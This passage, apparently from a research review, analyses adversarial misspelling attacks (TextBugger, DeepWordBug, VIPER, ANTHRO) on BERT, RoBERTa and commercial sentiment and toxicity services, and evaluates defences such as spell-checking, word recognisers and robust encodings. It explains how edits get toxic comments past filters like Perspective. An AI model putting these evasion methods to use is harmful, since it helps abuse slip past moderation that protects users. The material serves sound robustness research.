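The random changes almost never worked, even though they changed about 22 words in an IMDB review, compared with 9 to 15 for TextBugger. Random errors did far more harm to Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems, partly because Belinkov and Bisk misspelt many more words and partly because the tasks differ. A correct translation depends on nearly every word, while a reviewer who hates a film usually says so several times, and random errors are unlikely to affect every such statement. Two methods adapted from attacks on images, which shift the embeddings and then look for the nearest real words, succeeded 24% to 41% of the time.

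### Results on the services

For the black-box tests, Li and colleagues used ten sentiment services or models and five toxicity detectors. Not all were finished commercial products. They ran fastText, a Facebook tool, themselves, and for toxicity they had to train both it and IBM's classifier on the Wikipedia comments. These are the results for the five best-known sentiment systems on IMDB reviews and for all the toxicity detectors.

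| Task | System | Accuracy before | Success, DeepWordBug | Success, TextBugger | Words TextBugger altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Sentiment | Microsoft | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Sentiment | IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Sentiment | fastText | 86.7% | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
| Sentiment | Google | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
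| Toxicity | ParallelDots | 72.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Toxicity | Aylien | 74.5% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |
| Toxicity | IBM | 85.3% | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% |
| Toxicity | Google Perspective | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| Toxicity | fastText | 84.3% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% |

TextBugger fooled Amazon's service with the fewest changes, fewer than three words per review on average, and an attack took 4.6 seconds. Perspective was more robust, but changing about three words per comment still got most of the toxic comments past it.

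TextBugger beat DeepWordBug on every system. In these tests DeepWordBug altered a fixed 10% of the words and chose each edit at random, while TextBugger picked the best of five candidate edits, could use synonyms and lookalike characters, and stopped when it succeeded. Because the attacks differed in several ways at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The running times do suggest that ranking the sentences first is useful. On eight of the ten sentiment systems, TextBugger's speed advantage was larger for the long reviews than for the short ones, many of which are a single sentence.

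Later studies found that TextBugger altered far more of the text. In the tests reported in *ReinforceBug* (2021), it changed more than 59% of the words on average. It also broke web addresses by altering them, and *ReinforceBug* concludes that TextBugger's success rate is an overestimate. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) ran TextBugger on five classifiers of phishing mail. It succeeded against 54% to 94% of the texts they had classified correctly, and altered 22% to 68% of the words. Abdukhamidov and colleagues also found that TextBugger damaged the text heavily when they compared it with AdvChar.

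Differences in models, texts and versions of the program may account for part of this. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), which still uses TextBugger as a standard robustness test, runs the version in the TextAttack library. That version ranks words across the whole text, without the sentence step, and does not change common grammatical words. A success rate for "TextBugger" in a recent paper may therefore describe a somewhat different attack from the one in the table above.

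### Do the same misspellings fool other models?

An attacker who can make only a few queries to a commercial service could alter the text to fool their own model first, then submit only the finished version to the service. Li and colleagues tested this with texts they had altered to fool three classifiers of their own.

| Texts | Success on their other classifiers | Success on outside systems |
|---|---|---|
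| IMDB | 14.5% to 28.9% | 14.5% to 31.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.3% to 31.1% | 16.5% to 39.5% |
| Comments | 21.5% to 35.6% | 23.1% to 54.3% |

The paper calls this a moderate degree of transfer, but some of the figures may include mistakes the services would have made anyway. It doesn't say whether it counted only texts that the second system had classified correctly before the change. Amazon's service got 24.7% of the unaltered IMDB reviews wrong, and the transferred texts "succeeded" there 19% to 25% of the time. The highest rate for Rotten Tomatoes, 39.5%, is for Microsoft's service, which got 32.5% of those reviews wrong when they were unaltered. The evidence from Perspective is much better because it misjudged only 1.3% of the unaltered comments, while texts prepared against the three classifiers fooled it 38%, 26% and 23% of the time.

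DeepWordBug's texts transferred to other models more easily than TextBugger's. Much of the difference is probably due to the stopping rules, since TextBugger stops as soon as an edit changes the label, and its changes up to that point may not be enough to fool another model.

### What readers understood and what they noticed

Li and colleagues went further than Gao and colleagues by testing their texts on people. They took 500 original and 500 altered texts from the film reviews and the Wikipedia comments, choosing only altered texts that had fooled a classifier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled each text as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic, and marked any words they found suspicious or inappropriate. Each worker could judge at most 20 texts, and 297 people gave 3,177 usable answers.

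The workers gave the correct label to 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. Nearly all the mistakes were on a few ambiguous texts. The 0.6-point difference is convincing evidence that the changes left the correct label clear. It is weaker evidence that they preserved the full meaning, because the workers weren't asked to correct the misspellings or compare the two versions.

The workers marked 30.1% of the planted changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Li and colleagues conclude that their changes are inconspicuous. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot, followed by replaced characters, and words swapped for similar ones were the hardest. Among the replaced characters, workers often caught 0 for *o* but seldom 1 for *l*.

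The 30.1% refers to single changes, but an attacker needs the whole text to go unnoticed. If a worker had an independent 30.1% chance of spotting each change, the chance of spotting at least one would be 66% in a text with three changes (1 − 0.699³) and 97% in a text with ten. Real chances aren't independent, since some people read more carefully than others, but workers would probably notice something in most texts with several changes. The comparison with existing errors is also loose, because those included grammatical errors, and a worker whose main job is to label a film review has little reason to mark every wrong verb form.

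Readers can also overlook an error without finding it plausible. Many missed the 1 in *terrib1e* because it looks like an *l* in most typefaces, but a reader who saw it would hardly take it for a typo. A reader can also notice *folish* at once and take it for an ordinary mistake. Testing plausibility in the study would have required asking people what they thought of the errors they found. Morris and colleagues later proposed showing judges a shuffled mixture of real and altered texts and asking which ones a computer had changed. A text passes if the share of judges who pick it out stays below a set limit. In the 2022 evaluation of ANTHRO, readers were asked about plausibility more directly.

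### Correcting the spelling first

As a first defence, Li and colleagues ran the altered texts through Microsoft's spelling checker, which uses the surrounding words as context, and submitted the corrected versions.

| Task | System | Success without correction | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (IMDB) | Amazon | 100% | 20.8% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | fastText | 85.4% | 21.1% |
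| Sentiment (IMDB) | Google | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | IBM Watson | 97.1% | 27.1% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | Microsoft | 100% | 32.2% |
| Toxicity | IBM | 61.8% | 14.8% |
| Toxicity | fastText | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| Toxicity | Google Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| Toxicity | ParallelDots | 82.1% | 40.3% |
| Toxicity | Aylien | 68.4% | 42.7% |

The spelling checker stopped most of the successful attacks on film reviews but a much smaller share of those on Perspective, perhaps partly because checkers often don't suggest swearwords. After correction, DeepWordBug's success rate on the IMDB reviews was 10% to 16%, lower than TextBugger's. One cause is that the checker reversed fewer than 10% of TextBugger's word replacements, because a replacement such as *silly* is spelt correctly.

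These figures describe an attacker who doesn't expect the checker. If a service corrected every text before classifying it, TextBugger's queries would pass through the checker too, and the attack would automatically prefer changes that survive it. Li and colleagues mention a simpler countermeasure, which is to use more synonyms, or more swaps against Perspective and Aylien, because the checker corrected fewer than 40% of the swaps in the comments. They don't report what the checker does to the accuracy on unaltered texts, where it might "correct" names and slang. (Pruthi and colleagues built a stronger defence in the same year, with a model that learns to recognize misspelt words.)

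### Training on stored examples

The other defence was adversarial training. Li and colleagues added 2,000 altered texts to the training data of their own classifiers and trained them for ten passes. The attack's success rate fell from 80–95% to 11–28%. Accuracy on clean texts rose for some models and fell for others, by at most four points.

This figure isn't directly comparable with HotFlip's much worse 69% after training, because Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a new attack on the retrained classifier. *TextBugger* defines its figure as the share of adversarial samples that the new models misclassify, which means the models were tested on stored texts, and it describes no new attack. It also doesn't say whether those texts were separate from the 2,000 used in training.

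Stored texts are an easy test for the retrained models because the attack tailored them to the old ones. On IMDB, texts prepared against the LSTM fooled the logistic regression only 28.8% of the time and the CNN 23.8%, though neither had received any adversarial training. The retrained LSTM misclassified 11.6%, which is better, but the improvement is much smaller than the fall from 86.7% suggests. The retrained logistic regression misclassified 28.0% of the texts prepared against its original version, while those texts fooled the CNN and LSTM without adversarial training only 20.3% and 14.5% of the time. This comparison is rough because different kinds of model make different mistakes. A fair test would have run TextBugger again on the retrained models, and its success rate would very likely have been higher.

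### The services since 2018

All these results describe the services as they were in 2018. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them in the next version.

Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, described Google's replacement model for Perspective. It reads text byte by byte (a byte is one unit of stored text, usually a single letter in English) and learns how to group the bytes, so no word is unknown to it, even if misspelled. They tested it on English comments in which each letter had up to a 50% chance of being replaced by a readable substitute, such as *4* or *@* for *a*. The new model beat the older ones at every rate of substitution, but all of them got worse as the rate rose. After further training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, the new model fully regained its performance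 on comments of that kind. The first release, in December 2021, covered ten new languages. Existing languages, including English, stayed on their old models, although Lees and colleagues planned to move them to the new one as well.

Nobody can repeat the 2018 test on Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that its operators updated the model from time to time without publishing version numbers or announcing the changes. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the service, will shut it down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Amazon Comprehend, which failed on every review in 2018, still offers sentiment analysis, according to its AWS product page, but that result is no guide to how it would do today.

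## One-letter errors against BERT, and word recognition as a defence (Pruthi and colleagues, 2019)

TextBugger can misspell as many words as it takes to fool the classifier, and its search can miss an edit that would have worked. Pruthi and colleagues measured how much harm a single wrong letter can do when the attacker tries every permitted edit. They also built a defence that predicts the intended words before the text reaches the classifier.

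### Trying every edit

The attacker may swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, insert one, or replace one with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. The attacker may edit only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and may not change common function words such as *with*. For the nine-letter *beautiful*, these rules allow 6 swaps, 7 deletions, 208 insertions (26 letters in each of 8 gaps) and a few dozen keyboard replacements.

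The attack tries each possible single edit to the sentence until the label changes. If none works, it keeps the edit that left the classifier least confident and tries every edit on the remaining words. For a sentence with 1,500 possible edits, this takes at most about 3,000 queries, while testing every pair would take more than a million. The one-edit search is exhaustive, so its result is the true worst case under these rules. The two-edit result may understate the worst case, because the most harmful pair may not include the most harmful single edit.

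The classifier had to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", changing either *beautiful* to *beuatiful* or *downbeat* to *dwnbeat* was enough to make the label negative. Pruthi and colleagues attacked BERT and three smaller recurrent networks that took other kinds of input.

| Classifier's input | Accuracy on clean text | One edit | Two edits |
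|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |

BERT was the most accurate on clean text, but one edit overturned 49% of its correct answers, compared with 26% for the word-level model. The word-level model receives the same placeholder for nearly every misspelling of *beautiful*, while BERT gives the attacker a couple of hundred different inputs to try.

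The results for each kind of edit fit this explanation. With one edit, BERT's accuracy was 64.1% under swaps, 59.2% under deletions, 54.3% under keyboard slips and 46.2% under insertions. Insertions offer by far the most choice, and alone they did nearly as much damage as all four kinds together. The attacker can insert any letter, however far its key is from those of the letters around it, so many of these edits would not pass for typing slips. The number of errors is realistic, though, since one misspelling in a twenty-word sentence is a rate of 5%, about what Kukich gives for typed conversations.

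Short texts are easy targets because one word often decides the label. In Jezabek and Singh's tests, the same kind of search was much less effective on the longer film reviews.

Pruthi and colleagues also checked 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier and 50 unaltered ones. The sentiment was clear to human readers in 48 of the altered reviews and 49 of the unaltered ones. The sample is small, and the check covered only sentiment, not whether readers would take the errors for honest mistakes.

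### Recognising the intended word

The defence builds on a word recogniser from Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered bag of the letters in between. *University* becomes *U*, *y* and a bag with two *i*s and one each of *e*, *n*, *r*, *s*, *t* and *v*. *Uinversity* has the same representation, so swapping inner letters cannot affect the recogniser. A recurrent network reads these representations in order and predicts the correct word at each position, using the surrounding words as context.

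In tests with an error in every word of four letters or more, Sakaguchi and colleagues recovered 99.0% of words with scrambled middles, 96.7% of those with an extra letter and 85.7% of those with a missing one. Enchant, a common spelling checker, recovered 57.2%, 88.5% and 37.0%. Deletions are the hardest to correct because they remove information. For example, *mss* could be *mess*, *mass* or *miss*.

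The recogniser cannot distinguish between *form* and *from* by their letters, but few words can be confused in this way. Sperduti and a co-author found 1,372 such words in the British National Corpus, only 0.12% of its distinct words. Some are very common, so together they make up about 2.5% of the running text. When BERT used the rest of the sentence to choose between the candidates, it was right 96.6% of the time.

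Unfamiliar words are a more serious weakness. Sakaguchi and colleagues tested their recogniser only on words in its vocabulary, but an attacker can choose a word outside it. Pruthi and colleagues trained their own recogniser on film reviews in which they had misspelt the words with the four kinds of edit. It could output 10,000 words, or report that the word was unknown. They compared three fallbacks for unknown words:

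- **Pass through:** leave the word as the writer typed it.
- **Neutral word:** replace it with *a*, which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- **Larger model:** ask a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,470 words, trained on a bigger collection of film reviews.

The larger model works better as a fallback for the smaller one than on its own. When Pruthi and colleagues misspelt every eligible word, the larger model alone got 8.7% of the words wrong, while the two together got 6.9% wrong. The smaller recogniser had learned which words are common in this set of reviews.

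### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the safest

An attacker who faces this defence searches for a misspelling that makes the recogniser output something harmful. The more different outputs the attacker can produce, the better the chance that one of them changes the label. Pruthi and colleagues call this property sensitivity and define it as

S = average over sentences of [ #u( V(W(s₁′)), …, V(W(sₙ′)) ) / n ].

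Here s₁′ to sₙ′ are n misspelt versions of a sentence, W is the recogniser, and V converts its output into the form the classifier receives. #u is the number of distinct results.

Suppose an attacker tries ten misspellings of *bland*, and the recogniser identifies six of them but reports the other four as unknown. The larger model then gets two of those four right and mistakes the others for *blend* and *brand*. With BERT as the classifier, the three fallbacks give these results:

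| Fallback | What replaces the four unknown words | Wrong words | Different inputs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through | four different misspellings | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Larger model | *bland*, *bland*, *blend*, *brand* | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Neutral word | *a* each time | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |

Using the larger model leads to half as many mistakes as using the neutral word, but it gives the attacker an extra input to try. With a word-level classifier, passing the words through would also have a sensitivity of only 0.2, because all four misspellings would become the same placeholder.

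The measured values follow the same pattern. The accuracies are for the most harmful single edit of any kind.

| Fallback | Word errors | Sensitivity, word-level model | Accuracy, word-level model | Sensitivity, BERT | Accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through | 10.2% | 11.3% | 63.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Larger model | 6.9% | 13.1% | 59.6% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 63.2% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

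The word-level results are the clearest. The most accurate recogniser gave the least protection, only one point more than no defence, while the two with equal sensitivity did equally well. With BERT, the neutral word beat the larger model by only two points. All of these accuracies for BERT are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test on about 200 sentences, in which case the gap is four sentences. But the neutral word also beat the larger model with the other three classifiers, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

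A recogniser needs to preserve the information the classifier uses, as well as have low sensitivity. If it replaced every word with *a*, edits to the words would have no effect, but the classifier would have nothing to classify. Replacing only unknown words with the neutral word can also reduce accuracy where rare words matter. On the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%, partly because it replaced correctly spelt names. Passing unknown words through did not lower clean accuracy on this task, and accuracy under a one-edit attack was 84.5%, compared with 82.5% with the neutral word.

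### Comparison with other defences

Pruthi and colleagues compared the recogniser with After the Deadline, an open-source spelling checker that uses context, and with two ways of training BERT further on misspelt reviews.

| Defence for BERT | Clean text | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random edits | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
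| Spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The recogniser did best, though it lowered accuracy on clean text by two percentage points. It does not use the order of inner letters, so accuracy stayed at 88.3% after one or two swaps.

The spelling checker helped BERT but made the word-level model slightly easier to attack, lowering its accuracy under one-edit attacks from 58.6% to 55.8%. Sensitivity probably explains this too, since the attacker could make the checker output wrong real words as well as the placeholder. *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (2021) likewise found that a correction model gave limited protection against TextBugger when the attack could adapt its misspellings to the corrector.

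### Why adversarial training looks weaker here than in *TextBugger*

Adversarial training barely helped BERT against one edit, lowering the attack's success rate from 49% to 48%, and made it slightly worse against two. The far better results in *TextBugger* came from an easier test, which used stored texts prepared against the old models.

Pruthi and colleagues instead searched for new edits that fooled the retrained BERT, trained it on those examples, and repeated this until it stopped improving. BERT learned to classify the training examples correctly, but this didn't carry over to misspellings of other words.

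*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, says that testing any defence requires such a renewed attack. It calls an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is final, using knowledge of how the defence works. Fixed tests are still useful for comparing models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) uses Pruthi and colleagues' four edits to make a standard set of corrupted web texts, and states that this is not an adaptive attack.

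The two papers also used different models and texts, so the choice of test may not explain the whole gap. However, *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) found much the same with TextBugger itself. Retraining on texts from TextBugger and TextFooler made new attacks succeed less often, "but not significantly".

More thorough adversarial training can work much better. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for a harmful one-character edit to each sentence throughout BERT's training on film reviews, instead of adding a selection of examples afterwards. The success rate of new one-edit attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%. But accuracy on clean text also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%, and the training gave no protection against attacks that replace whole words.

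This narrowness also affects recent spam filters. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained filters on some kinds of altered message and tested them on others. Protection carried over almost completely to similar alterations but was much weaker against characters that look the same as ordinary letters but have different computer codes.

### One code for many spellings

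A recogniser can still make mistakes, and finding its worst one means trying every misspelling. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) avoided this search by giving each group of similar words, along with their misspellings, a single code and training BERT on the codes. If every allowed misspelling of a sentence has the same codes as the original, none of them can change the predicted label.

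Words that share a misspelling cause difficulty. *Aet* could be *at* with an extra letter or *abet* with one missing, and *abot* could be *abet* or *about*. To make the codes completely stable, all three words would have to share a code, even though *at* and *about* have no misspelling in common, and the classifier could then no longer tell the three apart.

Jones and colleagues balance the two aims with a score for each possible grouping:

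Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab, where

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)| and Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

The frequency of word w is ρ(w), and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that w and its misspellings can receive. A misspelling that several words share gets the code of the most frequent one. The one-hot vector of w is v(w), and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in w's group. Fid therefore drops sharply when two frequent words share a code. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3.

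Suppose the vocabulary consists of *at*, *about* and *abet*, with invented frequencies of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05.

| Grouping | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | −1.10 | 0 | −0.77 |
| *abet* with *at*, *about* separate | −1.05 | −0.09 | −0.76 |
| All together | −1.00 | −0.55 | −0.86 |

The middle grouping has the highest score of the three. It puts a common word and a rare one together but keeps the two common words apart. The actual method starts with 100,000 words, each in its own group, and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger improves the score most, until no merger improves it.

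The attacker in this study could make one edit to each word, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions. Replacing the words with codes leaves few distinct versions, so a program can check them all. For 66% of the film-review sentences, every permitted version had the same codes.

These figures are averages over six tasks, including film reviews and comparisons of two sentences. Jones and colleagues could run only a limited search on the first three systems, so the true worst cases may be lower than the figures shown.

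| System | Clean text | Limited search | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | |
| BERT trained on random misspellings | 83.1% | 12.2% | |
| Recogniser with neutral word | 78.2% | 35.3% | |
| Codes, greatest stability | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Codes, balanced | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The recogniser's average accuracy of 35.3% is much lower than the 75.0% Pruthi and colleagues reported, mainly because this attacker may misspell every word and the average includes harder tasks. On film reviews, the balanced codes guaranteed 80.7% accuracy with an edit in every word, more than the recogniser achieved against a single edit.

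This protection lowers accuracy on clean text by ten points, far more than the recogniser did in Pruthi and colleagues' tests. The loss was four points for recognising paraphrases in news text, but more than fifteen for deciding whether one sentence follows from another in a large collection of sentence pairs. Tasks like the second depend more on exact wording. The guarantee covers only the permitted edits. Charmer, a 2024 attack that is not bound by those limits, defeated both the codes and the recogniser.

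### Correcting text for language models

Correcting the input is less reliable for current language models than these results suggest. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelt 10% of the words in questions for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tried several repairs. After keyboard slips, a spelling checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage and 13% on mathematical word problems. After letter swaps, it lowered accuracy on both tasks. Asking the model to correct the text recovered half the loss on mathematics problems with keyboard slips, but reduced accuracy on the passage questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote information it needed to answer them. Each test used only 100 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

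Zhu and colleagues also built a corrector that looks for unusual words and replaces them with similar ones from a vocabulary. It restored the original word about two-thirds of the time but didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of eight tests on four small models. Wrong corrections did more harm than the misspellings, which were still recognisable as errors. Mistyped numbers are even harder to correct because a wrong digit usually produces another valid number, with no sign of an error.

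## Misspellings collected from online comments (ANTHRO, 2022)

The attacks described so far generate misspellings by rule, which can produce strings that nobody would type. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) built ANTHRO, an attack that uses only spellings found in real online text. They argue that readers are less likely to think a machine produced these spellings, and that fixed cleaning rules are less likely to undo them. Belinkov and Bisk had also inserted recorded human errors, but they picked them at random, while ANTHRO searches for the recorded spelling that does the most harm.

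### How many machine-made misspellings people really use

Le and colleagues first checked how many of the spellings that attacks produce appear in real comments. For each attack, they generated every variant it could make of the offensive words on a list. They searched Reddit for variants of five common offensive words, and counted a variant only if at least 50 different people had used it. They also searched 34 million comments from news sites for variants of over 3,000 words.

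| Attack | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug (lookalike version) | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |

ANTHRO leads partly because Le and colleagues had collected its spellings from the same kinds of site. TextBugger's 7.1% also understates its performance. It produced about 11,000 spellings that people use in news comments, not so far short of ANTHRO's 16,000. But it also produced some 141,000 others, and its search does not favour the ones people use.

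The DeepWordBug row is for a different attack from the one published under that name. Gao and colleagues made random edits to ordinary letters, such as *Compter* for *Computer*. Le and colleagues used the version in OpenAttack, a library of attacks, with its default settings, which replaces one character with a lookalike in each of at most five words, for example a Latin *o* with a Cyrillic one. Hardly anyone would type that by accident, so 0% is expected. The figure doesn't show how often people write misspellings like *Compter*, which they may well do.

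Real writers also alter words in ways that none of these rules cover. They repeat letters (*dirrrty*), put hyphens inside words (*vac-cine*), spell by ear (*republikan*) and capitalise part of a word to make a pun, as in *democRATs* and *repubLIEcans*. It is hard to say whether the puns preserve meaning, because a reader recognises the word at once but also sees an insult that the plain spelling doesn't contain.

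### Indexing words by sound

Le and colleagues gathered about 18 million sentences from nine collections. More than two-thirds came from a private set of hateful comments on news sites, and the rest from Wikipedia discussions, Reddit, Twitter, sensitive search queries and a list of bad words. They chose abusive material because its writers often disguise words, though most of its words are ordinary. The sentences yielded over 600,000 altered spellings.

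ANTHRO finds the altered spellings of a given word with an extended version of Soundex, an old system for filing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and a few other letters such as *h* and *y*, and turns the remaining consonants into digits. Similar sounds share a digit, so *d* and *t* are both 3, and a run of the same digit counts once. *Smith* and *Smyth* both become S530.

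The extended version, Soundex++, treats a lookalike such as *@* as the letter it resembles. It also keeps the first k + 1 letters instead of only the first, where k is a setting called the phonetic level. At k = 1, *dirty* becomes DI630. The *d* and *i* stay, the *r* becomes 6, the *t* becomes 3, the *y* is dropped and a zero fills the last place. *Dirrrty* gets the same code because its three *r*s count as one.

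A shared code isn't enough, since many unrelated words sound roughly alike. The index therefore returns only spellings within a set edit distance d:

G(w) = { v : S(v, k) = S(w, k) and Lev(v, w) ≤ d },

where S is the sound code and Lev is the edit distance. Suppose the collection contains four strings that resemble *dirty*. (*Dirrrty* is Le and colleagues' example, and the other three are added here.)

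| Spelling | Code at k = 0 | Code at k = 1 | Edit distance from *dirty* |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirrrty | D630 | DI630 | 2 |
| durty | D630 | DU630 | 1 |
| dirt | D630 | DI630 | 1 |
| dart | D630 | DA630 | 2 |

With k = 0 and d = 2, the index returns all four, two misspellings of *dirty* (*durty* and *dirrrty*) and two other words (*dart* and *dirt*). Raising k to 1 removes *dart* but also *durty*. Lowering d to 1 as well removes *dirrrty* and leaves only *dirt*, which is the wrong word. In general, a higher k and a lower d make each result more likely to mean the same as the original, but the index misses more genuine variants.

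Le and colleagues used k = 1 and d = 1 in their attack. With these settings, the index can't return *dirrrty*. By the formula, it also can't return a swap of two neighbouring letters, because a swap counts as two edits. However, at least one altered word in their published examples is at distance 2. Changes of case appear not to count as edits, since they list *demokRATs* as one edit away from *democrats*. The sound code also excludes some bad candidates, such as *gabrage* and *garage* for *garbage*, both of which TextBugger produced.

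ANTHRO leaves out many typos from hurried typing, including *teh*, and favours doubled letters, missing letters and phonetic spellings. Its spellings come from people, but they cover only some of the ways people misspell words.

### Attacking after the text has been cleaned

The attack scores and alters words one at a time, as TextBugger does, but it chooses replacements from the spellings that the index returns. The published algorithm sets no limit on how many words it may alter.

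Le and colleagues attacked BERT and RoBERTa, a successor trained for longer on more text. The version of BERT they used ignores capital letters and removes accents, while RoBERTa does neither. They took 200 texts from each of three collections of abusive comments, in three separate draws, and always tried to get an abusive text labelled harmless.

They repeated the attacks with up to three kinds of normalisation, which clean the text before the classifier reads it. The first removes accents, the second turns lookalike characters back into ordinary letters, and the third runs NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the three collections.

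| Model and cleaning | VIPER | DeepWordBug (lookalikes) | TextBugger | ANTHRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accents removed by default | 7% | 58% | 83% | 75% |
| BERT, lookalikes too | 6% | 4% | 81% | 75% |
| BERT, spelling too | 11% | 2% | 69% | 63% |
| RoBERTa, no cleaning | 100% | 44% | 79% | 85% |
| RoBERTa, accents | 10% | 48% | 79% | 85% |
| RoBERTa, lookalikes too | 12% | 3% | 81% | 87% |
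| RoBERTa, spelling too | 11% | 2% | 64% | 84% |

Simple character normalisation nearly eliminates the first two attacks, because each relies on one kind of substitute that a program can look up and reverse. The first two steps would not have changed Gao and colleagues' random letter edits.

NeuSpell lowered TextBugger's success rate by 14.7 points on average and ANTHRO's by only 7.5. Le and colleagues attribute this to the variety of human spelling, which a corrector trained on common or artificial errors can't anticipate. The separate results for the two models point to another cause. On BERT, NeuSpell lowered both attacks' success rates by about 12 points. ANTHRO's advantage came entirely from RoBERTa, where its success rate fell by 3 points and TextBugger's by 18. Only RoBERTa distinguishes capitals from lower case, and only ANTHRO, of the four attacks, used capitals. If capitals explain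 the gap, converting the text to lower case would remove much of it, but the cleaning steps didn't include this.

Le and colleagues also combined the two attacks in ANTHRO-β, which tries both TextBugger's candidates and the collected spellings for each word and keeps the most harmful one. After all three cleaning steps, it still succeeded on 83% of texts against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa. These figures appear in the paper's abstract, where they are easy to mistake for the results of the collected spellings alone.

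ANTHRO also fooled commercial services, succeeding 80% of the time on Google's sentiment service and 93% on its service for sorting texts by topic. On Perspective, the effect depended heavily on how the words and spellings were chosen. Le and colleagues took 200 toxic comments and replaced words at random with collected spellings. With half of the text altered, Perspective's score fell from 0.95 to 0.82. They call this score precision, but on toxic texts alone it is presumably the share recognised as toxic. When ANTHRO-β chose the words and spellings, the score fell to 0.12.

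### Other ideas of what readers can cope with

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduced VIPER, the attack that did badly after accents were removed. It relies on people recognising letters by shape, and replaces each character, with probability p, by one that looks similar. It uses no scoring function and doesn't query the model, so the attacker doesn't need to know which words matter.

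Eger and colleagues built three sets of character substitutes. For one, they compared small images of characters, so an *h* can become a *b*. For another, they used the characters' official names, so a lowercase *a* may become any character whose name describes a lowercase *a*. The simplest set gives every letter one accented version, as in *Ĉôffêê*.

Six university employees and students then tried to write out the original sentences. With 80% of the characters disturbed, they still recovered at least 93% of them in every condition. They restored 75% of the sentences with simple accents exactly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered sentences, where they made copying mistakes such as using the wrong quotation marks. The models did far worse. When 40% of the characters were replaced, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on fell below 60% of their usual score.

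This is strong evidence that people can read the text, but the annotators weren't asked whether it was plausible, and nobody writes *Ĉôffêê* by mistake. The accents are also very easy to remove. When Eger and colleagues replaced each odd character with the most similar ordinary one, the models' scores returned almost to normal. OpenAttack uses the accented set by default, which explains why VIPER fooled RoBERTa nearly every time and BERT hardly ever. The other sets contain characters from other alphabets, so removing accents would be a less complete defense against them.

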